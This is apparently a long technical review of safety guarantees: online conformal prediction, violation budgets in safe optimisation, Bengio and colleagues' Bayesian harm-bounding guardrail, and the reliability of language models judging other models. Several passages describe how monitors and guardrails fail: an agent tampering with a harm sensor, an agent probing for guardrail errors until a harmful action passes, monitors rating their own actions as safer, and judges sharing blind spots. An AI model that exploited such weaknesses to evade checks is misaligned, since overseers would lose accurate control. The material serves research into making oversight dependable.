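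| Two-sided bound after 1,000 steps | 18.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Highest possible error rate after 1,000 steps | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| Misses in a row, from the start, that make the range unlimited | 23 | 3 |
| Longest possible run of misses at any time | 223 | 23 |

The larger step size gives a stronger guarantee but less stable ranges, since three misses in a row at the start make the range unlimited. It also causes trouble when forecasts are good. After 181 hits in a row from the start, the working level passes 1 and the company gets an empty range, which is certain to miss. If the forecasts stay good, about one range in ten will be empty from then on.

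### Nine good weeks and one bad one

Suppose the company uses $\gamma=0.005$ and a fixed set of calibration scores. For nine mild weeks its hourly forecasts are almost perfect, so all 1,512 ranges contain the true demand and the working level climbs from 0.1 to 0.856, which makes the ranges very narrow. In the tenth week a heatwave arrives and all 168 ranges miss. The working level falls back to 0.1, and the error rate over the ten weeks is exactly 10 per cent. The guarantee still holds, although the company had no usable forecast during the heatwave, when it most needed one.

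Long-run coverage alone can't show that a method has learned anything, because a forecaster can reach the target coverage without looking at the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that outputs the unlimited range for the first 90 per cent of steps and an empty range for the rest. After $T$ steps, its error rate is within $1/T$ of the target. At 1,000 steps that is 0.1 percentage points, compared with 18 points for adaptive conformal inference. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) spreads the empty ranges evenly through time and uses the resulting "Trivial Predictor" as a baseline in experiments.

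Adaptive conformal inference usually does learn from the data. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. Coverage stayed about as close to 90 per cent as it would if each day had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss. A version with a fixed error level did much worse on some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But a 500-day window can still have 90 per cent coverage if its 50 misses fall on every trading day for ten weeks.

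### What a local guarantee costs

Limiting the errors in a particular week again requires an assumption about the data. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) run several copies of their method with different step sizes and favour those that have recently done well. For any stretch of a chosen length, they bound a loss that penalises working levels far from the ideal level, the one that would give exactly 90 per cent coverage at that step. The bound holds without any assumption about the data, but it is small only if the ideal level changes slowly.

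Turning the loss into coverage requires two more conditions. First, the working level at which the range would only just contain the true value must have a probability density above some known minimum everywhere between 0 and 1. Second, the curve that relates the working level to coverage must have a Lipschitz constant. The result therefore depends on a slope bound, as in the first example, and the system can't determine that bound from its own record of hits and misses.

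Even with these conditions, the bound is very loose. The theorem requires the largest step size to be slightly above 1, which makes its main constant at least 16. Over 500 steps with no drift, the resulting limit on the typical coverage error is above 100 percentage points, so it is vacuous. In simulations with step sizes up to 0.128, the method followed gradual and sudden changes well. The theory helps to explain this performance but doesn't guarantee it.

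Other work aims to shorten the periods of poor coverage. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) recalculate all recent scores with the latest model whenever a new outcome arrives, instead of keeping scores from an outdated one. The resulting prediction ranges were up to about 30 per cent narrower than those of existing methods, with coverage close to the target, but the guarantee still applies only over the long run.

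A strict long-run guarantee can also make coverage worse when the data are well behaved. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies this effect for i.i.d. data, where split conformal prediction would have worked anyway. Even an ideal forecaster, with exactly a 90 per cent chance of being right at each step, misses more often in some periods than in others, and its number of misses over 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of 30.

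Suppose a rule allows the number of misses to differ from the target by at most $\kappa T^{1-r}$, so a larger $r$ makes the rule stricter. With $\kappa=0.5$ and $r=0.3$, the allowance after 10,000 steps is about 315 misses, which the ideal forecaster would almost never exceed by chance. With $r=0.7$, the allowance is about 8, which the ideal forecaster would often exceed by chance. To obey this stricter rule, a method must sometimes output an unlimited range to prevent a miss, or an empty one to force a miss.

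Gui and colleagues proved that, up to $r=1/2$, a single algorithm can satisfy the rule on every sequence and still learn as fast as split conformal prediction on i.i.d. data. It is split conformal prediction with an override that acts only when the next outcome could break the rule. They also proved that for stricter rules, with $r>1/2$, the number of steps on which any method's hits and misses differ from those of an ideal forecaster must grow at least as fast as $T^r$. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size corresponds to $r=1$, and its coverage keeps fluctuating even on i.i.d. data.

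A safety engineer would normally want only an upper limit on the number of misses. Gui and colleagues note that any slowdown in learning depends on the looser of the upper and lower limits. A strict upper limit with no lower limit therefore doesn't slow the rate of learning, and nobody has to force errors when the system is performing well.

### Safe optimisation with a budget of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) extends adaptive conformal prediction from forecasting to SafeOpt, an optimiser whose choices act on the world. SafeOpt's guarantee requires a bound on a norm, which engineers rarely know. The paper's method, Safe-BOCP, drops that bound and adjusts its level of caution using a running count of unsafe trials.

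As in SafeOpt, the system may try a setting if the lower end of its predicted interval, $\mu-\beta\sigma$, is at least 0. A running score $v_t$ determines $\beta$. When $v_t$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.67, when $v_t$ is 0.95, $\beta$ is 1.96, and when $v_t$ reaches 1, $\beta$ is infinite and the system may use only its known safe starting points. After each trial,

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+\eta(\mathrm{err}_t-a),$$

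where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the trial was unsafe, $\eta$ is the step size, and $a$ is slightly below the target rate of violations.

Suppose the designers allow 30 per cent of 50 trials to be unsafe, with $\eta=2$ and $v_1=0$. Then $a$ is 0.276. The system starts with $\beta=0$, which leaves no margin for error, so it may try any setting whose predicted safety value is not negative. If the first trial is unsafe, $v$ rises to 1.45 and the system returns to a starting point. One safe trial there lowers $v$ to 0.90, and the system can explore again with $\beta$ at about 1.6.

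The proof resembles the earlier one. Since the system can't cause a violation once $v$ reaches 1, $v$ can never exceed $1+\eta(1-a)$. Adding up the updates then limits the number of violations, whatever the function looks like. Zhang and colleagues choose

$$a=\frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha-1-\frac{1-v_1}{\eta}\right)$$

so that the limit is exactly the permitted share $\alpha$ of the $T$ trials.

Their theorem covers every target rate above zero, but the proof works only if $a$ is positive, because $v$ must fall during safe trials. The permitted number of violations, $T\alpha$, must therefore be more than 1. With 50 trials and a target of 1 per cent, it is only 0.5, so the theorem would have to guarantee no violations at all, and the first trial outside the starting set could be one.

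Within these limits, the method works as Zhang and colleagues intended. On an artificial function with the wrong kernel, SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30 per cent for much of the run, although it is designed to have none. Safe-BOCP stayed within its 30 per cent limit and found a slightly better solution. With the right kernel and a valid norm bound, however, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials and reached about 83 per cent of the best possible value, while Safe-BOCP reached 84.5 per cent with a permitted violation rate of 10 per cent. SafeOpt therefore seems much better if an engineer can justify a norm bound, since it avoids all violations for a small loss in performance.

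The guarantee depends on some facts about the world, although Zhang and colleagues call it "assumption-free". The starting points must be safe and stay safe, because the system relies on them whenever it has used up its allowance. The system also needs feedback on each violation before the next trial. If readings are noisy, there must be a limit on how often large errors occur. The method then counts any reading below a positive margin as unsafe, and the guarantee holds with a stated probability over the noise.

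The system must also be able to continue after a violation. In one of their experiments, the system recommends films, and a recommendation counts as unsafe if the viewer rates it below 4 out of 5. A viewer who dislikes ten films out of 100 has lost some time, and the poor ratings improve later recommendations. This harm is recoverable, so it is sensible to guarantee only a limit on how often it happens.

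Their paper also mentions a company testing new drugs on patients, where an unsafe trial is one that causes side effects. If these are mild and temporary, a budget might be acceptable. If a drug can kill, becoming more cautious after a death does not help the patient who died. A headache would also add as much to the violation count as a death, just as a rating of 3 adds as much as a rating of 1.

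When harm is irreversible, the chance of the first violation matters most, and Safe-BOCP doesn't limit it. The method learns from events like the unsafe reading at 0.5 in the slope example, but its guarantee provides no warning before they happen.

### When the system sees only some outcomes

All these proofs require feedback on whether each prediction or trial was an error. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) shows that the long-run error rate still approaches the target if this feedback arrives after a fixed delay, but more slowly. The method divides the sequence into interleaved phases, each with its own working level, so that feedback on each level arrives before that level is used again. With ten phases in 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.005$, each phase can have 21 excess misses, so the highest possible error rate rises from 12 to about 31 per cent.

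Outcomes that never arrive are a more serious problem. Suppose the electricity company learns the true demand for 70 per cent of hours, and its ranges missed in 10 per cent of those. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 7 per cent, if the ranges were right in all the other hours, to 37 per cent, if they were wrong in all of them. Tu and Giesecke (2026) prove in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* that the observed data can't determine coverage on the hidden steps, because misses there "leave no trace".

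Tu and Giesecke point out another weakness in the original proof. The working level has a lower limit only because an unlimited range always contains the outcome. If a practical system uses a wide but finite range instead, the proof no longer works. They use a finite range, set by the largest score among similar units. They recover a long-run guarantee by assuming that outcomes go missing completely at random and adding a condition on the calibration data.

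A safe system decides which actions to take and sees results only for those, so its outcomes don't go missing at random. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the resulting record can be. For example, suppose half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 95 per cent of the mild cases and 5 per cent of the severe ones. If the predictions for the drug are right for 94 per cent of mild cases and 14 per cent of severe ones, coverage among treated patients is 90 per cent. If everyone took the drug, coverage would be 54 per cent.

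In one experiment, a prediction set with nominal 90 per cent coverage contained only about 42 per cent of the outcomes that one action would have produced. In another, coverage for the actions actually taken stayed almost exactly on target while coverage for the other actions got worse, so the problem did not show up in the system's own record.

The remedy weights each observed error by one divided by the probability of the action. If the doctors gave the drug to a patient with probability 5 per cent, an error on that patient counts 20 times. On average, the weighted errors make up for the ones that nobody saw. The guarantee requires the correct probabilities and a minimum probability for every action in every situation, so it doesn't cover a system that gives unsafe actions zero probability. With a minimum of 1 per cent, the system will on average take each action at least 200 times in 20,000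 rounds, including actions it rates as dangerous.

Sometimes feedback reveals an error but not the right answer. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) considers a search tool whose user can identify the right document only if it is among those shown. If it isn't, the feedback shows that the list was too short but not by how much. The paper's method handles this for i.i.d. data, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends the approach to data that need not be i.i.d.

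Asking someone is a safer way to collect the missing information than acting. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that, in each round, must either make a prediction and never see the outcome or ask for the correct answer. The intended application is a cheap monitor that checks a language model for safety and can pass difficult inputs to a human or a stronger model.

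The system asks for an answer in a random share of rounds, $T^{-1/3}$ on average. Each answer shows how every possible threshold would have done in that round, and the system then favours those with the best estimated record. The method works for any sequence of inputs fixed in advance, and the guarantee is an average over the system's own random choices. Coverage is at least a chosen level minus an allowance that shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$. With 100 candidate thresholds, the bound gives an allowance of about 53 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and about 5 points after a million, when the system has asked for about 10,000 answers.

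These questions provide an independent check without requiring the system to take an unsafe action. The method therefore suits a monitor, because a reviewer can often judge a message without first letting it through. It doesn't help an engineer tuning a new machine if the only way to find out whether a setting is safe is to try it.

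## An agent that bounds its own probability of harm

Adaptive conformal prediction counts errors after they happen, which is too late if a single error can be fatal. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check before each action. The agent uses its own observations to compute a cautious upper bound on the probability that the action will cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the bound exceeds a limit $C$. The agent's own choices determine what it observes, but this does not invalidate the bound. Unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, however, it can be false if the prior gives the true hypothesis too little weight.

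### The most cautious plausible theory

The agent starts with a list of theories. Given everything that has happened so far, each theory assigns a probability to every possible next observation and a probability of harm to every action. One of them, the true theory, describes the process that generates the observations, but the agent doesn't know which one it is. It gives each theory a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem.

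The obvious guardrail would average the theories' harm probabilities, but it can allow an action that is dangerous under the true theory. Suppose an action has no chance of causing harm under theories with 98 per cent of the weight, and a 50 per cent chance under a theory with the other 2 per cent. The average is 1 per cent, so a guardrail with the threshold $C$ set at 5 per cent allows the action, even though the risk is 50 per cent if the minority theory is true.

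Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The safe choice is to follow the most pessimistic member. But with enough theories, at least one will predict harm from any given action, so the agent has to ignore implausible theories without ever ignoring the true one. To do that, it needs to know how low the true theory's weight can fall.

With i.i.d. observations, the true theory would eventually outweigh all the others. The theorem doesn't establish when this happens, a problem it shares with "dishonest" confidence bands. An agent's observations are also not i.i.d., so the main result drops that assumption.

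### How far the true theory can fall

Suppose two theories about a coin each have weight 0.5. The true one gives heads a probability of 50 per cent and its rival gives 90 per cent. The true theory's weight falls to 0.357 if the coin lands heads and rises to 0.833 if it lands tails. The reciprocals of these weights are 2.8 and 1.2, which average 2, the same as the reciprocal of the starting weight.

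This works for any list of theories. Let $w_j$ be the current weight of theory $j$ and $P_j(z)$ the probability it gives to the next observation $z$, with a star for the true theory. After observing $z$, the reciprocal of the true theory's weight is

$$\frac{1}{w_*'}=\frac{\sum_j w_j P_j(z)}{w_* P_*(z)}.$$

To average this over what might really happen, multiply by $P_*(z)$ and sum over $z$. The factor $P_*(z)$ cancels, which leaves

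$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{w_*'}\right]\ \le\ \frac{1}{w_*}\sum_j w_j\sum_z P_j(z)\ =\ \frac{1}{w_*},$$

because each theory's probabilities add up to 1, and so do the weights. (The inequality allows for observations that are impossible under the true theory.) Mathematicians call a quantity that never grows on average a supermartingale.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a non-negative supermartingale has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes this as a version of Markov's inequality that covers a whole sequence at once. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20.

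If the true theory has prior weight $p$, the reciprocal starts at $1/p$. Ville's inequality then gives

$$\Pr\big(\text{the true theory's weight ever falls below } \delta p\big)\ \le\ \delta.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the cut-off is 0.0005. An agent that heeds every theory with at least this much weight will, with probability at least 95 per cent, heed the true one at every step. There can be at most 2,000 such theories, since the weights add up to 1. The highest harm probability among them is the cautious bound. (The rule in the paper compares each theory's weight with the combined weight of the theories ranked at or above it, so it may keep more of them.)

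The cut-off could not be much higher. Suppose the first observation is whether some event happens. The true theory, with prior weight 0.01, gives the event a 5 per cent chance, its only rival gives it a 100 per cent chance, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If the event happens, the true theory's weight falls to 0.000505 and stays there.

Because Ville's inequality covers all steps at once, the agent doesn't have to split its allowance for error among rounds, as the safe explorers did. The risks of separate actions still add up. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk would cause harm 93 per cent of the time. To keep the total below 1 per cent, $C$ would have to be 0.04 per cent. There would also be up to a 5 per cent chance that the agent had stopped taking the true theory into account.

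### Data that the agent selects

The proof puts no condition on how the agent picks its actions. Each theory predicts the next observation given the history and the latest action. If the agent picks actions using only the history, the probability of its choice is the same under every theory and cancels in Bayes' theorem. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) uses the same argument to build confidence sets that are valid under any rule for choosing the next query.

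In the slope example, suppose the agent gives a prior weight of 0.01 to the function that drops steeply after 0.4. Noise-free readings to the left of 0.4 all fit this function, so its weight can only rise as they eliminate other functions. The weight stays far above the cut-off, and the function gives the query at 0.5 a harm probability of 1, so the guardrail blocks that query. A Bayesian agent can't discredit a theory by avoiding the places where that theory's predictions differ from those of other theories.

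### Theories chosen afterwards

The agent may use its data to choose actions, but not to choose the theories or their prior weights. Suppose it tosses a fair coin 20 times and then adds a theory under which that exact sequence was certain, with a prior weight of 0.01. The true theory, that the coin is fair, has a prior weight of 0.99 but gave the sequence a probability of about one in a million, so its weight falls to about 0.0001. This would happen with any sequence, although under the theorem the true theory's weight should fall below 0.0495 in at most 5 per cent of runs.

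The proof fails because it requires each theory's probabilities to add up to 1 over everything that could have happened, and the agent has given probability 1 to whatever did happen. If the agent had listed all 1,048,576 such theories in advance, they would have shared the weight of 0.01, and the true theory would have stayed at 0.99.

Changing the assumed minimum for the true theory's prior weight causes a similar problem. Suppose a theory with weight 0.0008 blocks a profitable action. The designers then decide that the true theory must have had a prior weight of at least 0.02, which raises the cut-off to 0.001 and excludes the theory that blocked the action. Designers who do this whenever a warning is inconvenient will discard the true theory when it is the source of the warning.

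An agent could legitimately use its data to add theories partway through if it restarted the calculation, counted only later observations and reserved part of its 5 per cent for the new run. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes a similar method, which fixes its first estimate before seeing any data, then updates it and scores each new estimate only on later observations.

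### What the agent must assume

The agent's list of theories has to include the true one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent has only two theories, which give heads a probability of 90 and 10 per cent and start with equal weights. Whenever heads lead tails by four, the weight of the 10 per cent theory falls below 0.0005 and the agent ignores it. Later tails will lead by four, and the agent will ignore the 90 per cent theory instead. Bengio and colleagues use a coin of this kind to show that the weights may never settle if the true theory is missing. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) shows that bad behaviour can become permanent in a similar situation. In its model of an agent with mistaken assumptions, making honesty more rewarding than flattery does not ensure that the agent behaves honestly.

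A theory close to the truth may be good enough for a short time. Suppose the true probability of an observation is never more than 1.01 times what the theory gives, and the theory never understates harm. The chance that the agent loses this theory can then grow by a factor of up to 1.01 with each observation. The 5 per cent limit becomes 13.5 per cent after 100 observations and reaches 100 per cent after about 300, when the guarantee becomes vacuous.

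*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum post, objects that checking whether the truth is on the list means checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. This objection is strong for an agent that can act anywhere, but weaker for a machine whose engineers can list the ways it might behave.

A broader list of theories is more likely to include the true one. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow theories of any length written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, and they argue that this covers every known scientific model. But a longer list leaves less prior weight for each theory, and the agent needs to know a minimum for the true theory's weight. If the prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit in its description,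 a theory that takes 1,000 bits gets a weight of about $10^{-301}$. The cut-off would be 20 times lower than that, and with so many theories, some would predict harm from almost any action.

The definition of harm also has to be right. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records harm. While the sensor works, the data fit both equally well, so with a low enough cut-off the agent will probably take both into account. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But someone has to put that theory on the list, because no reading from a working sensor would suggest it.

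### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten possible features each arm has, but it doesn't know which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and each pull adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible sets of paying features is a theory. The agent gives these theories equal prior weights, so the true theory's prior weight is known to be 1/1,024.

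The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a fixed level of about 4.1. Pulling an arm with an average reward of 4 therefore causes an explosion about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for an average of 3 and 2 per cent for an average of 2. Each of the 10,000 episodes lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

For 95 per cent confidence, the cut-off must be below about 0.00005. Cut-offs close to zero led to few explosions, but the agent got little reward because the guardrail rejected almost everything. Before the first pull, the agent must allow for the theory that every feature adds reward. With $C$ at 10 per cent, it may then pull only an arm with at most two features, and about 57 per cent of episodes have no such arm.

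With cut-offs close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate cut-offs, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories, and in some settings it had more explosions and less reward. The theorem gives no guarantee for cut-offs above 1/1,024. With high cut-offs, the bound exceeded the true harm probability more often than the theorem required, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50 per cent, the bound was usually too low.

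The experiment favored the averaging guardrail because the simulation drew the features that gave reward from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. This made the averaged harm probabilities correct over many episodes. The cautious bound is more useful when nobody knows how likely each theory is, and the experiment didn't test that case.

More data may not correct excessive caution. In the slope example, a theory with a sudden drop just beyond 0.1 could block the query that would refute it, and the agent would never move. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops this idea with an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes acting alone risky. In the long run, the agent does about as well per step as the best mentor. When it acts alone, it also doesn't cause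 any given event with a simple description until a mentor has caused that event. Its safety therefore depends on the mentors, who know things that the agent's own data can't show.

### When a network estimates the weights

The theorem assumes exact weights. A computer can calculate them for 1,024 theories, but for theories about the real world it would have to approximate them, probably with a trained neural network, and the theorem doesn't cover the network's errors. The guarantee depends on theories with weights as low as 0.0005, which are hard to estimate accurately. If the estimated weights were never less than half the true ones, halving the cut-off would restore the guarantee, but someone would have to justify that factor of two.

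In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio replies that estimates can converge to the exact posterior as computing power grows, even without more data. He acknowledges that any real network will make mistakes and that an agent might learn to exploit them. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000, independently each time. An agent that proposes 1,000 different harmful actions then has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

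Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit developing a predictor called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is to build a tool that companies could attach to their existing models.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a fuller reply about approximation. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so they argue that its errors have no reason to favour a harmful plan. Serious harm would usually require many errors that all help the same plan. They prove that

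$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. In one example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if its guardrail makes 100 wrong judgements about each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of dangerous predictors would be $10^{-20000}$. The 1 per cent is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Nobody can calculate either quantity directly in practice. Tests can refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small but can't confirm it.

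This argument addresses whether the predictor develops hidden goals, and it leaves much of the original objection unanswered. The paper doesn't cover harm from unintended, uncoordinated mistakes or from adversarial queries. An agent that searches for loopholes doesn't need the predictor's errors to be coordinated, because it can pick out the ones that suit its plan. The paper also judges danger by the exact posterior, so a hazard that the posterior misses doesn't count. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

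To handle the remaining errors, Bengio and colleagues recommend widening safety margins and withholding answers when the approximation may be poor. Setting those margins requires an estimate of how large the errors are, and they leave a method for making that estimate to future work.

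## Language models as judges of language models

A guardrail built on a neural network needs an estimate of how often the network is wrong. Developers who test language models for safety need a similar estimate, but people can't read millions of outputs. Developers therefore often have a language model, called a judge, label each output harmful or harmless. They then use the share labeled harmful as evidence of how safe the tested model is. The judge is sometimes the tested model itself or another model from the same family.

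*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to help build its cleaned dataset and to measure every rate of harmful responses in its results.

### The number that verdicts can't supply

Suppose a judge flags 2 per cent of a model's outputs, and its developers know that it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful outputs, $s$ the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The flagged share is then $p=s\theta+f(1-\theta)$, so

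$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

This is a standard correction for imperfect medical tests, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply to judges. With $p=0.02$ and $f=0.01$, the answer depends on $s$:

| Harmful outputs the judge catches | True share of harmful outputs | Missed per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1% | 5 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 102 |
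| 10% | 11.1% | 1,000 |

The judge's verdicts could be identical in all three rows. Reading more of them makes $p$ more precise but gives no information about $s$.

A second judge doesn't necessarily help. If two judges pass every output and 2 per cent of the outputs are harmful, the judges always agree and are each 98 per cent accurate, but they catch none of the harmful outputs.

As with Roxanne's gauge and dipstick, agreement between judges is informative if their mistakes are independent. Suppose two equally accurate judges each pick the better of two responses, and they agree 82 per cent of the time. If they do better than chance and their errors are independent, each is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, each is right only about 66 per cent of the time. So we need to know how often different models make the same mistakes.

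### Shared mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions. The judges had no answer key. Goel and colleagues also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form, and used those answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge, beyond the similarity that their accuracy alone would produce.

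Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51 per cent.

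Goel and colleagues note that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe a simple mechanism in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*: a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

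Both papers also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. Better judges may therefore not solve the problem. A better judge makes fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them may be mistakes that every other good model would also miss.

### Do judges favour their own work?

A judge might also be especially lenient towards its own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test. For each of 12 judges, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

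On the coding tests, most judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. The ratio doesn't show how often either kind of mistake happened, and GPT-5 was still the most accurate of the 12 judges on these tests, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. On a test of following instructions, only two of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

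In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) doubt that much of the self-preference measured in LLM judges is favouritism. A model mostly errs on questions it finds hard, and on those it may accept any model's wrong answer. To test this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. About half of the self-preference results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

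This finding is a good correction to the earlier studies, but it does little to support a safety claim, because a judge that can't recognise a certain kind of harm will approve text containing it, whoever wrote the text. The finding matters more for the remedy. A judge from another model family would remove the favouritism but could easily have the same gap.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias* and found that models often rated an action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated. A developer who tests a monitor only on stored examples may therefore overestimate how well it will monitor its own actions.

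### What a panel is worth

Many evaluators use several judges and take a majority vote. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, a common formula for how many independent judges they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies as judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, the judges matched the trusted label 71 per cent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. At that correlation, the three were worth an estimated 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the average judge.

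On 400 pairs from a general benchmark, the same three judges were much more accurate, at 92 per cent, but the correlation was almost as high, at 0.56. Adding weaker open models made the panel more varied. On the safety pairs, eleven judges of mixed ability were equivalent to about 3.1 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 71 per cent of the time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern with nine judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

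Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and a judge marked wrong may have sided with a large minority. Even so, the result is evidence against treating a unanimous panel as near-certain. Statistical methods that weight judges by their estimated accuracy recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when given the correct answers.

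### Where judges match people

Several studies report that safety judges agree well with human labels. They often measure this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude judge and a human annotator agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on whether each of 185 responses gave usable harmful help. The annotator couldn't see the judge's labels, and none of the tested models came from the judge's company. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority vote of three judges matched human labels about 94 per cent of the time, on 200 responses per language. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, though on only 80 examples. *IndicSafe* (2026) reported a more moderate kappa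 of 0.64 from a much larger check, with 18 annotators and 3,000 outputs.

These results show that model judges can be useful despite shared errors. But an agreement rate counts missed harm and false alarms alike, and a safety claim depends mainly on missed harm. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93 per cent of 200 responses, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it passed a response that people called harmful.

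That sample contained 100 responses the judge had flagged and 100 it had passed, and 13 per cent of the passed responses were harmful. Suppose the same rates held for a model when the judge flags only 2 per cent of its outputs. About 15 per cent of the model's outputs would be harmful, and the judge would catch only about 13 per cent of the harmful ones. A safer model would presumably have fewer harmful outputs among those that pass, but the balanced sample can't show how many fewer.

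The paper argues that these misses make its results conservative, because the judge undercounts harm most for the methods that produce the most harm. That holds if the judge catches the same share of harm under every method. Cleaning data with the same judge could undermine that assumption by removing the kinds of harm the judge recognises and leaving the kinds it misses.

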